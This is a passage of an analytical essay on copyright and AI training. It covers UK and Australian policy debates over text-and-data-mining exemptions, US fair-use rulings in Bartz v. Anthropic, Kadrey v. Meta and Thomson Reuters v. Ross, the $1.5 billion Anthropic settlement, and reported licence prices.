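- The UK's AI sector contributed about £12 billion in 2024 and could contribute £20 billion to £90 billion in 2030.
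- The part of that sector which develops frontier models contributed about £2 billion in 2024.
- The creative industries contributed £146 billion, of which £62 billion came from software and computer services, including AI firms.

The range for the AI sector in 2030 assumes no reform and comes from applying annual growth of 10 to 40 per cent to the 2024 figure. Those growth rates are based on earlier technologies, from railways to mobile phones. The department also expects the creative industries to add £60 billion a year by 2035 if past trends continue, but that projection excludes any effect of AI.

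It could not estimate how much licensing revenue an exemption would remove, how many fewer works creators would then make, how many owners would opt out, or how much investment would follow. It also could not determine how far copyright slows the use of AI. The survey evidence suggests the effect is small, since about 1 per cent of businesses said that copyright risks were preventing or delaying adoption.

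If removing the risk secured 1 per cent of the projected gain from adoption, Britain would gain £0.55 billion to £1.4 billion a year. A fall of about 0.7 to 1.7 per cent in the output of the creative industries other than software would cancel that gain. The true share could be larger or smaller, because the firms that worry about copyright may be unusually heavy users of AI. On this rough estimate, an exemption could bring either a net gain or a net loss, and the £140 billion figure is far too large to use as its benefit.

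Data costs are similarly uncertain. The department notes that the worldwide market for training datasets was worth £2.2 billion in 2024, about 1 per cent of investment in AI, and infers that these costs have little effect on what users pay. But developers took much of their data without paying, so this figure is a poor guide to the cost of licensing all of it.

### Growth claims and the location of training

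Supporters of an exemption, including the think tanks Onward and the Tony Blair Institute, argue that it would help Britain's AI industry grow. But as in the EU, most of the benefit the department projects comes from firms using AI, and under Options 0 and 2 they could go on using foreign models. Option 1 puts that access at risk, and the department warns that Option 3 could too, if burdensome transparency rules led developers to delay or withdraw their products. The large adoption figures are therefore an argument against strict conditions on imported models, and supporters cannot also count them as gains from letting developers train in Britain for free.

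The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says it knows of no frontier training in British data centres, although people in Britain design frontier models. Google DeepMind, for instance, is based in London and trains abroad. Research and design jobs can evidently exist in a country where the models are not trained, which weakens the claim that Britain must exempt training from copyright to keep those jobs.

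Britain's share of the world's notable AI models fell from about 11 per cent in 2010–14 to 3 per cent in 2020–24 and to zero in 2025. The department thinks copyright probably contributed, along with energy costs and a shortage of computing power. But copyright law became slightly more permissive in 2014 and has not tightened since, so a stricter law cannot explain the fall. The same law could have become a bigger obstacle as models came to need more data, but electricity prices could also have become a bigger obstacle, even without rising.

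Other evidence for growth is suggestive at best. American research cited by the department found that technology and hardware firms spent 5.25 per cent more on research in countries with fair use than in countries with more restrictive rules. These countries differ in many other ways, so the figure cannot show what Britain would gain by changing one law. About a third of British AI start-ups say they are considering relocating, but they cite funding and access to a larger market more often than regulation.

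The case for an exemption is stronger for small firms. A company that adapts an existing model to legal or medical documents may not be able to afford to move the work abroad, so British law restricts it more than it restricts Google. The department considers this effect plausible but lacks evidence of its size. If small specialised developers are the ones affected, though, Parliament could write a narrower exemption for them or give them access to a cheap collective licence.

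The department also assumed two possible futures. In one, developers continue to train freely in other countries and creators are not being paid anyway, so a British exemption changes little. In the other, foreign court rulings or better technical barriers lead to more licensing, so a British exemption would attract more developers but creators would also lose more income. An exemption would therefore be most effective as industrial policy when British authors had the most income to lose.

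### Australia's refusal of an exemption

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, raised the possibility of a text and data mining exception in an interim report. Thomson Geer's *The copyright dilemma of AI* (2025) describes the proposal as a fair dealing defence. In Australia this defence covers only purposes listed in the statute, and the use must also be fair to the copyright owner. A court could therefore have refused it to a developer whose copying damaged an author's market.

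The Commission estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. Like the British totals, this figure measures the gain from AI in general. The Commission made a more modest case for the exception itself, reasoning that large models were already being trained abroad on unlicensed works, so a change in Australian law was more likely to help smaller, specialised models trained in Australia.

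The government rejected the idea on 26 October, before the Commission had finished. Rowland, in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, ruled out an exception that would let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission". According to Mallesons' *Creators first no text and data mining for Australia*, the attorney-general's reasons were that creators are "the lifeblood of Australian culture" and should share in the benefits of AI. These reasons concern culture and fairness more than incentives, so they would justify paying a novelist even if the novelist would have written the book anyway.

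Rowland sent the question of payment to a reference group of owners, developers and other interested parties. The options included a statutory licence, a scheme run through collecting societies, and voluntary licences (Milicevic and Giles, 2025, *Copyright and AI*). Under a statutory licence, the law permits the use, and owners are entitled to payment but cannot refuse the use.

The Commission had retreated by December. In its final report, it called changes to copyright law "premature" and recommended three years of monitoring first, according to York Park Group's *Copyright was built for humans. AI has changed the context*. This was sensible in terms of incentives, because the licensing market was new and a mistaken exemption might be hard to reverse. The Commission's decision also meant that neither the government nor its economic advisers supported an exemption at the end of 2025.

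### Data centres as a bargaining chip

Developers then linked copyright to investment. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, met the Australian treasurer in April 2026 to discuss entering the country and building data centres, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026). Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026) reports that a politician called the proposal a "dirty deal".

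*Australia vs. AI* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese seemed to refuse on 15 July, when he warned that "not everything produced in Australia is up for grabs". He said that no company should train on Australian works without the artist's control, including "control of the price and value of their work". That standard rules out a scheme that sets the price for the artist, even if the price is generous.

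Two months later, Senator David Pocock tabled confidential government documents titled *AI on Australian Terms*. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two proposals. Under one, a developer that had signed deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material whose owner had not protected it. Under the other, developers would sign with collecting societies and similar bodies, whose licences would also cover non-members in the same industry. In both cases, creators who objected would have to "digitally protect" their work.

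Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokeswoman, called this an exemption with an opt-out, which the government had ruled out. She was right about consent, since silence would count as permission. But the government's refusal in October 2025 concerned free use, and both proposals involve some payment.

### Who would be paid

Later descriptions of the plan differ from the September documents. In a letter of 19 October, News/Media Alliance (2026) and other owners' groups described a safe harbour for developers who contribute to a funding pool or reach a set number of deals, and a vague form of extended collective licensing. In mid-November, Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) listed the government's two options as a central fund for creators and a minimum number of agreements. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026),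 an alliance of creative industry groups, wrote on 2 November that the government had released no draft law.

The latest proposal provides for payment, but no published terms specify how much would be paid, how that amount would be set, or who would qualify. Different versions of the proposal would also pay different people.

| Version | Who receives money | What the other owners receive |
|---|---|---|
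| Minimum number of deals | Owners who sign with a developer | Nothing, unless they protect their work and sell access |
| Extended collective licence | Members of a collecting society, and non-members it can identify and pay | Depends on how well the society traces them |
| Central fund | Creators who qualify under rules not yet published | Depends on the same rules |

Requiring a minimum number of deals is the version that does the least to preserve incentives. Suppose 200 publishers hold useful archives and a developer needs 50 agreements. Once it has them, it can use the unprotected works of the other 150 without paying. Each publisher therefore has reason to accept a low offer rather than risk being left out, and the developer can choose the cheapest 50. An individual novelist would probably never receive an offer.

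A central fund could reach more people, but it encourages new work only if the payments depend on producing it. If a fund of A$100 million paid 50,000 registered artists equally, each would get A$2,000 whether or not they made anything that year. The income would be welcome, but it would not give a writer more reason to write another book. Payments linked to new publications, or to how much developers use a work, would be a stronger incentive, though use in training is hard to measure.

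An extended collective licence comes closest to preserving the incentive while reducing the number of negotiations. A collecting society can bargain over the price and pay more for works in greater demand. However, authors can refuse only by opting out, so Albanese's promise of control would depend on whether digital protection was cheap and effective.

### Opposition in November

The Digital Creators Coalition argued that a fund or statutory licence would reduce copyright from a right to refuse use to a right to payment. On incentives, it predicted that weaker protection would reduce the supply of good new work, which developers also need, but it did not estimate by how much. On competitiveness, it warned that the EU and the United States would shut out models trained under Australian rules. This overstates present law, because the EU's copyright duty mainly requires developers to respect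 opt-outs, and courts in Munich and London disagree on whether a trained model can be a copy.

The coalition's argument about treaties is stronger. Australia's trade agreement with the United States obliges it to treat American copyright owners no worse than Australian ones, so a fund that paid only Australians for training that also used foreign works would probably cause a dispute. Paying foreign owners too would increase the fund's cost or reduce the Australian share.

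Rod Sims, who, as head of the competition regulator, designed the code that made Google and Meta pay Australian news companies, said the proposals could turn Australia into a "tax haven" for AI. He wants developers to negotiate or go to court. Australasian Lawyer reports that he said developers would deal with far fewer suppliers than supermarkets do. He also warned that foreign owners might challenge the plan as an acquisition of property without "just terms", which the Australian constitution forbids.

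The supermarket comparison works for news companies and record labels, but not for the millions of people who have written something on the web. Neely (2026), a technology adviser, reports in *Technically impossible* that Jeffrey Bleich, Anthropic's special envoy, told a parliamentary inquiry that licensing every piece of content was "technically impossible". The Australian developer Trellis Data said it could build competitive models without weaker copyright protection. Neely thinks both may be right, because a specialised model needs far less material than a general one. But developers have also failed to seek licences that are easy to get. The music licensing body APRA AMCOS says that no major AI platform has asked it for an Australian licence in four years.

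In late November, APRA AMCOS welcomed a finding by the parliamentary committee on AI that creators must keep control of their work, in *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026). According to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026), Anthropic had told the committee that it understood the government was considering a "conditional approval" close to statutory authorisation. The Point is published by the Australia Institute, a think tank that opposes the plan.

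### Whether a mid-sized country can attract training

Developers say that copyright affects their choice of location. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary called it a "gating problem" and said the company would not be ready to discuss training in Australia until somebody solved it. Information Age reports that Anthropic will lease part of a proposed A$32 billion data centre hub in Queensland, and expects to run its models there rather than train them unless the law changes.

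O'Leary's statement is part of a negotiation, so it may exaggerate. The Queensland deal is more informative because it commits money, and it offers evidence for both sides. Anthropic signed before the law had changed, which suggests that Australia can attract data centres without an exemption. But if the hub is built, a later exemption could bring training to Australia fairly easily, because the land, power and at least some of the chips would already be there. Britain would have much more to change, because its electricity is expensive and it has no frontier training.

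An exemption in the United Kingdom or Australia would add little for American developers while they can train at home without licences. It would mainly be insurance against losing in American courts. Suppose a developer sees a 20 per cent chance of a ruling that would cost it $2 billion, and could avoid the whole cost by training in Australia. The exemption would then be worth $400 million to the developer. It would stay in Texas if building enough capacity in Australia cost $500 million more, but the exemption could lead it to choose Australia if the difference were only $100 million.

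Japan and Singapore already offer the same insurance, and a third or fourth country with an exemption adds little to a developer's choices unless it also has cheap power and plenty of land. Australia may have both, so it is a better test than Britain of whether copyright law determines where developers train their models. Even there, the developer would own the finished model and sell it worldwide, so Australians would gain construction work, some permanent jobs and tax revenue, but no special claim on the technology. The government could also seek those benefits by offering cheaper power or faster planning approval, at the expense of taxpayers in general instead of writers and musicians.

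## How US courts have read copyright's purpose in training cases

How much developers would pay for a legal refuge in Australia depends on how they expect to fare in US courts. By the end of November 2026, those courts had ruled on fair use in three prominent training cases. The judges agreed that copyright exists to encourage new works, but disagreed about whether that purpose extends to income authors lose to AI output.

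### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California ruled on 23 June 2025 in a suit against Anthropic by the novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers. It was the first substantive decision on how fair use applies to generative AI, according to the Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*. The court's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) distinguished between the different things Anthropic had done with the writers' books.

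In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded books from shadow libraries: 196,640 in a collection called Books3, at least five million copies from Library Genesis and at least two million from a third site. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little legal and business trouble as possible. Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books, many of them used, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic kept all the files in a permanent library, and its engineers chose sets of books from it to train particular models.

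| What Anthropic did | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copied books to train models | Fair use | The use was highly transformative, and no infringing output reached users |
| Scanned books it had bought | Fair use | One digital copy replaced one paper copy and stayed inside the company |
| Built a library from pirated books | Not fair use | The downloads replaced copies that Anthropic could have bought |

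Alsup compared training to reading. People may have to pay to get a book, he wrote, but nobody charges them each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. He relied on the Supreme Court's statement that a sufficiently different use can promote progress "without diminishing the incentive to create". The plaintiffs did not claim that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had given users infringing text, and Alsup said the case would have been different if it had.

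Alsup accepted some facts that fit poorly with the theory of non-expressive use. Anthropic valued books like the plaintiffs' for their expression, because its customers wanted Claude to write well. He also assumed that the models had memorised the books. The Munich court treated memorisation as an infringing reproduction, but Alsup held that any copies inside a model served the same transformative purpose as the training.

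The authors said they would lose income from training licences and from an explosion of competing works, and Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that they were right. He wrote that a market for training licences could develop, but that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to exploit it. He compared the competing works to those that would result from teaching schoolchildren to write well, and wrote that the Act does not protect authors against competition.

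### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same Northern District of California court, also ruled for a developer but rejected much of Alsup's reasoning. In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), he wrote that copyright law is concerned above all with "preserving the incentive for human beings to create artistic and scientific works". He expected training on protected works without permission to be illegal in most cases.

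Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for downloading their books from shadow libraries to train its Llama models. Meta had first tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But the rights to license books for training generally belonged to individual authors rather than publishers, and no collective body could license them. Some publishers ignored Meta, and only one named a price. Meta then found that Library Genesis held most of the works it had been negotiating for, and gave up on licences. This is good evidence that licensing books was difficult in 2023, but Meta also had little reason to keep trying once it had a free supply.

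The authors relied mainly on two theories of harm. The first was that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books, but experts could not get it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any book, even with prompts designed to extract training data. The second was that Meta had deprived the authors of licence fees, which Chhabria rejected, as Alsup had. Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, had earlier taken the opposite view and counted harm to a potential market for training data, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

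Chhabria thought a third theory could have won. A model trained on copyrighted books might flood the market with similar books and so reduce sales of the originals, even if none of its output infringed. This is market dilution. He expected its effects to vary:

- Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson would lose some.
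- Ordinary romance and spy novels could lose many sales, and classic literature perhaps none.
- The effect on memoirs was unclear, because people read them for who wrote them.

Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors’ Revenge* quotes the judge, who also warned that AI-generated books might stop "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed or earning enough to continue. If he is right, the loss falls mostly on new and little-known writers, whose decision to write is most likely to depend on sales.

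But the thirteen authors barely mentioned dilution and offered no evidence of it, so Meta won. According to Winters and Mechling (2025), in *From Input to Impact*, any "meaningful evidence on market dilution" would have kept the plaintiffs' claim alive. The ruling binds only those thirteen people. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) also points out that the passages on dilution are dicta, remarks that were not necessary to the decision and that other courts need not follow.

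### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the developer Ross Intelligence in its copyright dispute with Thomson Reuters. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the ruling the first American appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. The dispute began before generative AI was common. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Ross, a start-up, wanted to sell a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from opinions.

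In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains how Ross trained its program. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded by how well they answered the question. The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. The program learned from the memos which kinds of passage answer which kinds of question. The trial court found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

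The appeals court agreed and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with their owner. It advertised against Westlaw and charged similar prices, and some law firms switched. Judge Montgomery-Reeves also noted that Ross's system was not generative, because it only returned existing passages.

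The incentive argument for Thomson Reuters is that its investment in headnotes would earn less if any rival could use them to build a replacement for Westlaw. Westlaw subscriptions pay the editors' salaries, which are part of the first-copy cost of headnotes. Ross's contractor also could have written the questions without the headnotes. The drafters used them because they made the questions easier to frame.

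The ruling is still a problem for the view that only infringing output counts as harm. Ross showed its customers passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns, and no headnotes, so Thomson Reuters lost customers to a product that displayed none of its editors' writing. A novelist could make the same complaint about losing a reader to an AI thriller. Alsup had distinguished the trial ruling in *Ross*, reasoning that the start-up trained a search tool to compete with a search tool, whereas a language model does something new. Chhabria had also written that training a model designed to produce competing books could be less transformative than training a general-purpose one. A company that trains a model specifically to write romance novels would therefore be closer to Ross's position than Anthropic or Meta was.

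Proof of lost sales probably helped too. In April 2026 the same appeals court had favoured UpCodes, a company that republished technical standards that legislators had written into building codes. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that the owner of those standards had not proved that UpCodes took its market, and that Thomson Reuters seemed better placed to show concrete harm.

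Interest groups disagreed about the decision's wider importance. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gave the copyright owners' view. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) called the ruling a disservice to fair use and faulted its treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. The decision does not bind the courts in California and New York, where most cases against generative AI developers are pending.

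### The case for counting dilution

The Copyright Office endorsed the dilution theory before Chhabria did. In its May 2025 report on generative AI training, the Office acknowledged that the theory was new but said that the fourth factor covers any effect on a work's market. If thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones the model was trained on. Dilution can also hurt musicians whom streaming services pay from a shared pool, because each play of an AI track takes a share of it.

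Chhabria considered Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren inapt because one person with an AI model can generate countless books in a tiny fraction of the time it would take to write them. Landes and Posner's economic model helps explain why this matters. Someone who learns to write and publishes a rival spy novel has spent months on it and must recover that cost, so people stop writing spy novels when another one would no longer be profitable. Someone who prompts an AI model for a spy novel has spent almost nothing and, much like a copier who never paid for the manuscript, can profit at nearly any price above the cost of distribution.

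But unlike a copier, who sells readers the same book, a person using the model may offer them a new one. If readers like the new book just as well, they get more novels for less money, and the incentive rationale gives no reason to protect the more expensive way of making them. Dilution harms the public when it drives out books that readers would have valued more, for example because nobody could find them among the AI-generated ones. It also does harm if developers need new human writing to improve their models but don't pay enough to sustain it.

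### The case against counting it

Critics of the theory prefer Alsup's reading. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) called his analysis "thoughtful and well-reasoned". McSherry and Noble (2026) give the fullest reply to Chhabria in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress*, written for a civil liberties group and a technology industry coalition, some of whose partners develop generative AI. The brief is from the Mosaic litigation, a later training case in which novelists are suing the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML.

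They argue that copyright prevents people from copying expression and deliberately leaves everything else open to competition. Naomi Novik taught herself to write by writing fan fiction and later published fantasy novels that compete with the books she learned from. If readers buy other romance novels instead of Julia Quinn's Bridgerton books, Quinn has no claim unless those novels copy her expression. They think a court that counted such lost sales as harm would let authors claim whole genres and styles.

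McSherry and Noble also recall that portrait painters once feared the camera, but it eventually revived portrait painting and let painters sell reproductions of their work. This one encouraging example is weak evidence of how authors will fare if their readers mainly want a quick, familiar story.

Their argument about liability is weaker. They say judges should apply the rules on secondary liability to what users do with a general-purpose tool, and they cite a 2026 Supreme Court decision that protected an internet provider whose customers infringed copyright. But MosaicML copied the books itself, and that copying needs a fair use defence. Under the fourth factor, courts consider how the copying affects the market, and competition from users' output could be one of its effects.

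The two sides also disagree about the value of AI output. According to The Illusion of More's *AI Works Do Not “Compete” with Works of Authorship*, copyright does not exist to encourage material that no human made, so Alsup was wrong to describe it as competing with books. McSherry and Noble answer that people use AI to create things of their own, and that the Copyright Office has registered more than 6,000 such works. Both points may be correct, since a person can contribute a great deal or almost nothing to AI output. A book's copyright status is also a poor guide to whether readers enjoy it.

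### What each reading has to assume

Chhabria's reading fits the incentive rationale better. An author who cannot recover the cost of a book will not write it, whether readers chose a pirated copy or a lawful substitute. Alsup's reading more accurately describes what authors have traditionally been able to control, but it satisfies the incentive rationale only if enough people would keep writing despite the competition, or if the new AI-assisted works are worth at least as much to readers as the works that go unwritten. Alsup assumed that competing works would multiply but did not examine how that would affect the supply of human writing.

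The dilution theory has its own assumptions, including that readers accept AI books as substitutes and that the unlicensed copying causes the dilution. In the earlier example, the author needs 40,000 to write the book and expects 50,000. If competition from a model trained on protected novels cuts those earnings by 30 per cent, to 35,000, the author doesn't write it. How much the copying contributed to that loss depends on what the developer could have built without it.

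| Earnings lost to a model trained without unlicensed novels | Left for the author | Did unlicensed copying stop the book? |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 42,500 | Yes |
| 25% | 37,500 | No, the author would have given up anyway |

Authors who want to win on dilution should therefore compare their sales with what they would have sold if the developer had trained only on licensed and public domain text. Economists have started to measure the effects of AI output on markets, but this comparison is harder because a model trained only on such text usually does not exist.

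An author who won would also get less protection than the theory suggests. Chhabria stressed that a developer who loses on fair use will often just have to pay for a licence. The price would depend partly on the book's value to the developer, which might be much less than the author loses to the competition.

### Whether piracy defeats a transformative purpose

Anthropic and Meta both took books from shadow libraries, yet Anthropic lost on that issue and Meta won. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup of the Northern District of California treated the pirated library as a separate use because Anthropic kept books it had decided never to train on. He also doubted that any developer could justify pirating books it could have bought, even if it immediately used them for training and then deleted them, but he said he did not need to decide the case on that basis.

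Chhabria, a judge on the same court, the Northern District of California, replied that calling a download piracy "begs the question", since fair use analysis exists to determine whether the copying was unlawful. He judged Meta's downloads in light of their eventual purpose, training. He thought the source could still matter because bad faith may count against a defendant, but he described the law on bad faith as unsettled. The Copyright Office took a middle position in its May 2025 report, saying that knowingly using pirated works should count against a developer but not decide the case on its own.

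The Mosaic paper argues for a firmer rule. As McSherry and Noble describe the argument, a transformative purpose cannot excuse a developer who did not license or otherwise lawfully acquire every copy in the training set. The paper denies that this would make good faith a factor in fair use again, and says developers who need the data should license it.

McSherry and Noble object that the authors are relying on Alsup's doubts instead of his decision, and that the Supreme Court has become sceptical of good faith as a test. They give the example of a reporter who lies to get a politician's private papers, where refusing fair use could deprive the public of important revelations. They also warn about shared datasets. In one study, at least 64 per cent of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 were built with data from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 9.5 petabytes of web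 pages. The researchers who use it did not choose what went in. Like Sag, they think licensing cannot work on that scale.

These are good objections to requiring a licence for everything, but they do not address Alsup's narrower concern about copies that a developer "could have purchased or otherwise accessed lawfully". The politician's papers were not for sale, and anyone can read an open web page for free, so a rule limited to works on sale would cover neither. Such a rule would also be practical for books, since Anthropic bought millions of them without negotiating any training licences.

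### What the author loses

Alsup wrote that pirated copies displaced demand for the authors' books "copy for copy". Training on a bought copy does not, because the developer has paid the same price as any reader. But the loss from piracy is tiny for a single title. If an author earns $2 on each new copy, ten developers who download the book instead of buying it cost the author $20, which makes no difference to someone who needs $40,000 to write it.

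The author may not lose even that. Anthropic argued that it could have borrowed books or bought used ones, and Alsup acknowledged that it later bought used copies. Authors earn nothing from those sales, so a developer can comply with a rule on lawful acquisition and contribute almost nothing towards new books. Buying used copies may help authors slightly by reducing the supply, especially if the developer destroys them after scanning.

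The lost sale matters more as a precedent. Anthropic argued that one lost sale was too small to consider, and Alsup answered that courts must ask what would happen if they allowed such conduct generally. Anthropic's own lawyer conceded that if a research purpose excused taking any textbook, it "would destroy the academic publishing market". Such a rule would hardly affect a popular novel, but a specialist book might sell 300 copies, 200 of them to universities and companies that want it for research. If those buyers could all legally download it for free, the publisher would lose two thirds of its sales and might never commission the book.

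Downloading can also spread copies to other people. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that by default uploads pieces of a file to other users while it downloads the rest. One of Meta's engineers wrote a script to stop uploads after a download had finished, but it apparently did not stop them during the download. The authors argued that Meta must have uploaded at least some of what it downloaded, and Meta replied that this did not prove it had uploaded any of their books. Chhabria left that claim for later. If the claim is true, the lost sales could include sales to people who got the books through the same network, as well as sales to Meta.

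The incentive argument gives a sound reason to punish piracy even when training itself is fair use, but enforcing the rule against piracy will not fund much new writing. The rule's financial effect so far has come mostly from the threat of damages, which led Anthropic to settle before trial.

### Claims about innovation and national need

Developers have also warned judges that a ruling against them would damage the technology. Chhabria called the suggestion that adverse rulings would stop it "ridiculous". Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, and he reasoned that if protected works are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, reports that Chhabria also rejected Meta's claim that requiring payment for training text would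 harm the public, but counted in Meta's favour the new expression that Llama would help people create.

Alsup was more enthusiastic about the technology, which he thought among the most transformative that many people would see in their lifetimes. He also wrote that the Copyright Act contains no "carveout" for AI companies. He accepted, based on the authors' evidence, that Anthropic could have trained its models without their books, or without any books, by spending more on writers, engineers and electricity. But he found it reasonable to use so many because training needs billions of words. His reasoning supports the claim that training without the books would cost more, which is much weaker than the claim that a country without an exemption would lose the AI race. Neither judge based his decision on competition with China.

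Ross's lawyer made the broadest claim, telling the Third Circuit that the trial ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution" (argument transcript, 2026). The judges wrote in their opinion that, despite appearances, the case raised ordinary copyright issues. Ross had also pointed the court to a statement by the Justice Department, which supports OpenAI in separate litigation partly on national security grounds. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters denied that the statement helped Ross's fair use defence.

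Judge Charles Breyer set a hearing in the Mosaic case for 30 October 2026. By the end of November, neither he nor the judge in charge of the OpenAI litigation in New York appears to have ruled on fair use. The Mosaic plaintiffs have argued market dilution directly, which the *Kadrey* plaintiffs did not, so Breyer may have to rule on an issue that Chhabria could only discuss.

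## The Anthropic settlement and the market for training licences

Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case in August 2025, two months after Judge Alsup held that its library of pirated books was not fair use. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Alsup's successor on the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The sum works out at about $3,000 a book, but this is not the price of training on a book.

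### Which books qualified and who gets the money

Anthropic had downloaded about seven million files from two shadow libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, but the settlement covers only 482,460 works. *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the criteria. A book needed an ISBN or an ASIN, Amazon's identifying number. It also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The Authors Guild explains that many of the other files were duplicates, foreign editions, or books not registered in time.

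Copyright exists without registration, but American owners generally must register a work to claim statutory damages, the fixed sums that made the case so dangerous for Anthropic. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes an author who lost the payment on three books because the publisher had never registered them. Owners of books outside the settlement can still sue.

By mid-April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the listed works. Money for unclaimed works goes to the claimants. The lawyers requested $187.5 million in fees, and the judge awarded them about $101.6 million. Writer Beware reproduces a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan that about $3,127 remains for each claimed work after fees and costs.

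Authors and publishers normally split this equally if their contract is still in force, while an author who has recovered the rights keeps the full amount. For textbooks and other educational works, the contract determines the shares, according to the Authors Guild. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and stands to receive about $21 million. Many authors resent the equal split, though publishers pay part of a book's first-copy cost. An author's half, about $1,560, is less than 4 per cent of the 40,000 that the novelist in the earlier examples needed to write a book.

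The lawyers for the class in *Bartz v Anthropic* expected no payments to class members before the end of 2026 (Pawlak, 2026). About 70 per cent of the money should come in a first stage and the rest later, because Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027. The first appeal concerns only lawyers' fees and should not delay payment, according to *Publishers’ Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). A later appeal, by a class member who objects to the exclusion of unregistered books, might delay it.

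### What Anthropic paid for

Anthropic paid for having acquired the books illegally. It told the court that no part of the two pirated collections was used to train any language model it had released commercially. That statement does not cover unreleased models or Books3, another pirated collection that Anthropic had downloaded. But if it is true, the $3,000 cannot be a fee for training the Claude models that customers use. Anthropic also has not conceded that it owes such a fee. In Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), Anthropic's deputy general counsel cites the case as a landmark showing that training on books is fair use.

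Owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying, including any copying for training, up to late August 2025. But after Alsup's ruling, a claim about training was worth little unless a higher court reversed it. Owners kept every claim about what the models produce and about anything Anthropic does later. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. It therefore did not get a licence to use the books in future, which a buyer of training rights would want.

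The size of the payment reflects the threat of statutory damages, which normally start at $750 a work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the listed works alone, damages could have ranged from $362 million to $72 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* reports that Anthropic cited "inordinate pressure" to settle and possible damages above $1 trillion, roughly the maximum for seven million books. If a new copy costs $30, Anthropic paid about a hundred times the retail price for each listed work. A court might have ordered it to pay more, or it might have paid nothing if it had won on appeal.

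A class action can hardly set up a licence for future training. In 2011 a court rejected a settlement over Google's book scanning partly because it would have released future claims, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. The price of training therefore has to come from voluntary deals between copyright owners and developers, or from a legislature.

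### Reported licence prices

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports that AI developers and copyright owners had signed about 280 licensing deals by April 2026. Most of the prices are secret. Those below are among the few made public, and several date from 2024 or earlier.

| Material | Seller | Reported price | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
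| News | News Corp | Over $250 million for several years | The publisher |
| Books | HarperCollins | $5,000 a title for three years | Half to the author, half to the publisher |
| Images | Shutterstock | $104 million from AI licensing in 2023 | Shutterstock, which pays contributors a share |
| Music | Warner | Undisclosed | Depends on artists' contracts |
| Forum posts | Reddit | $203 million in contracts lasting two to three years | Reddit |

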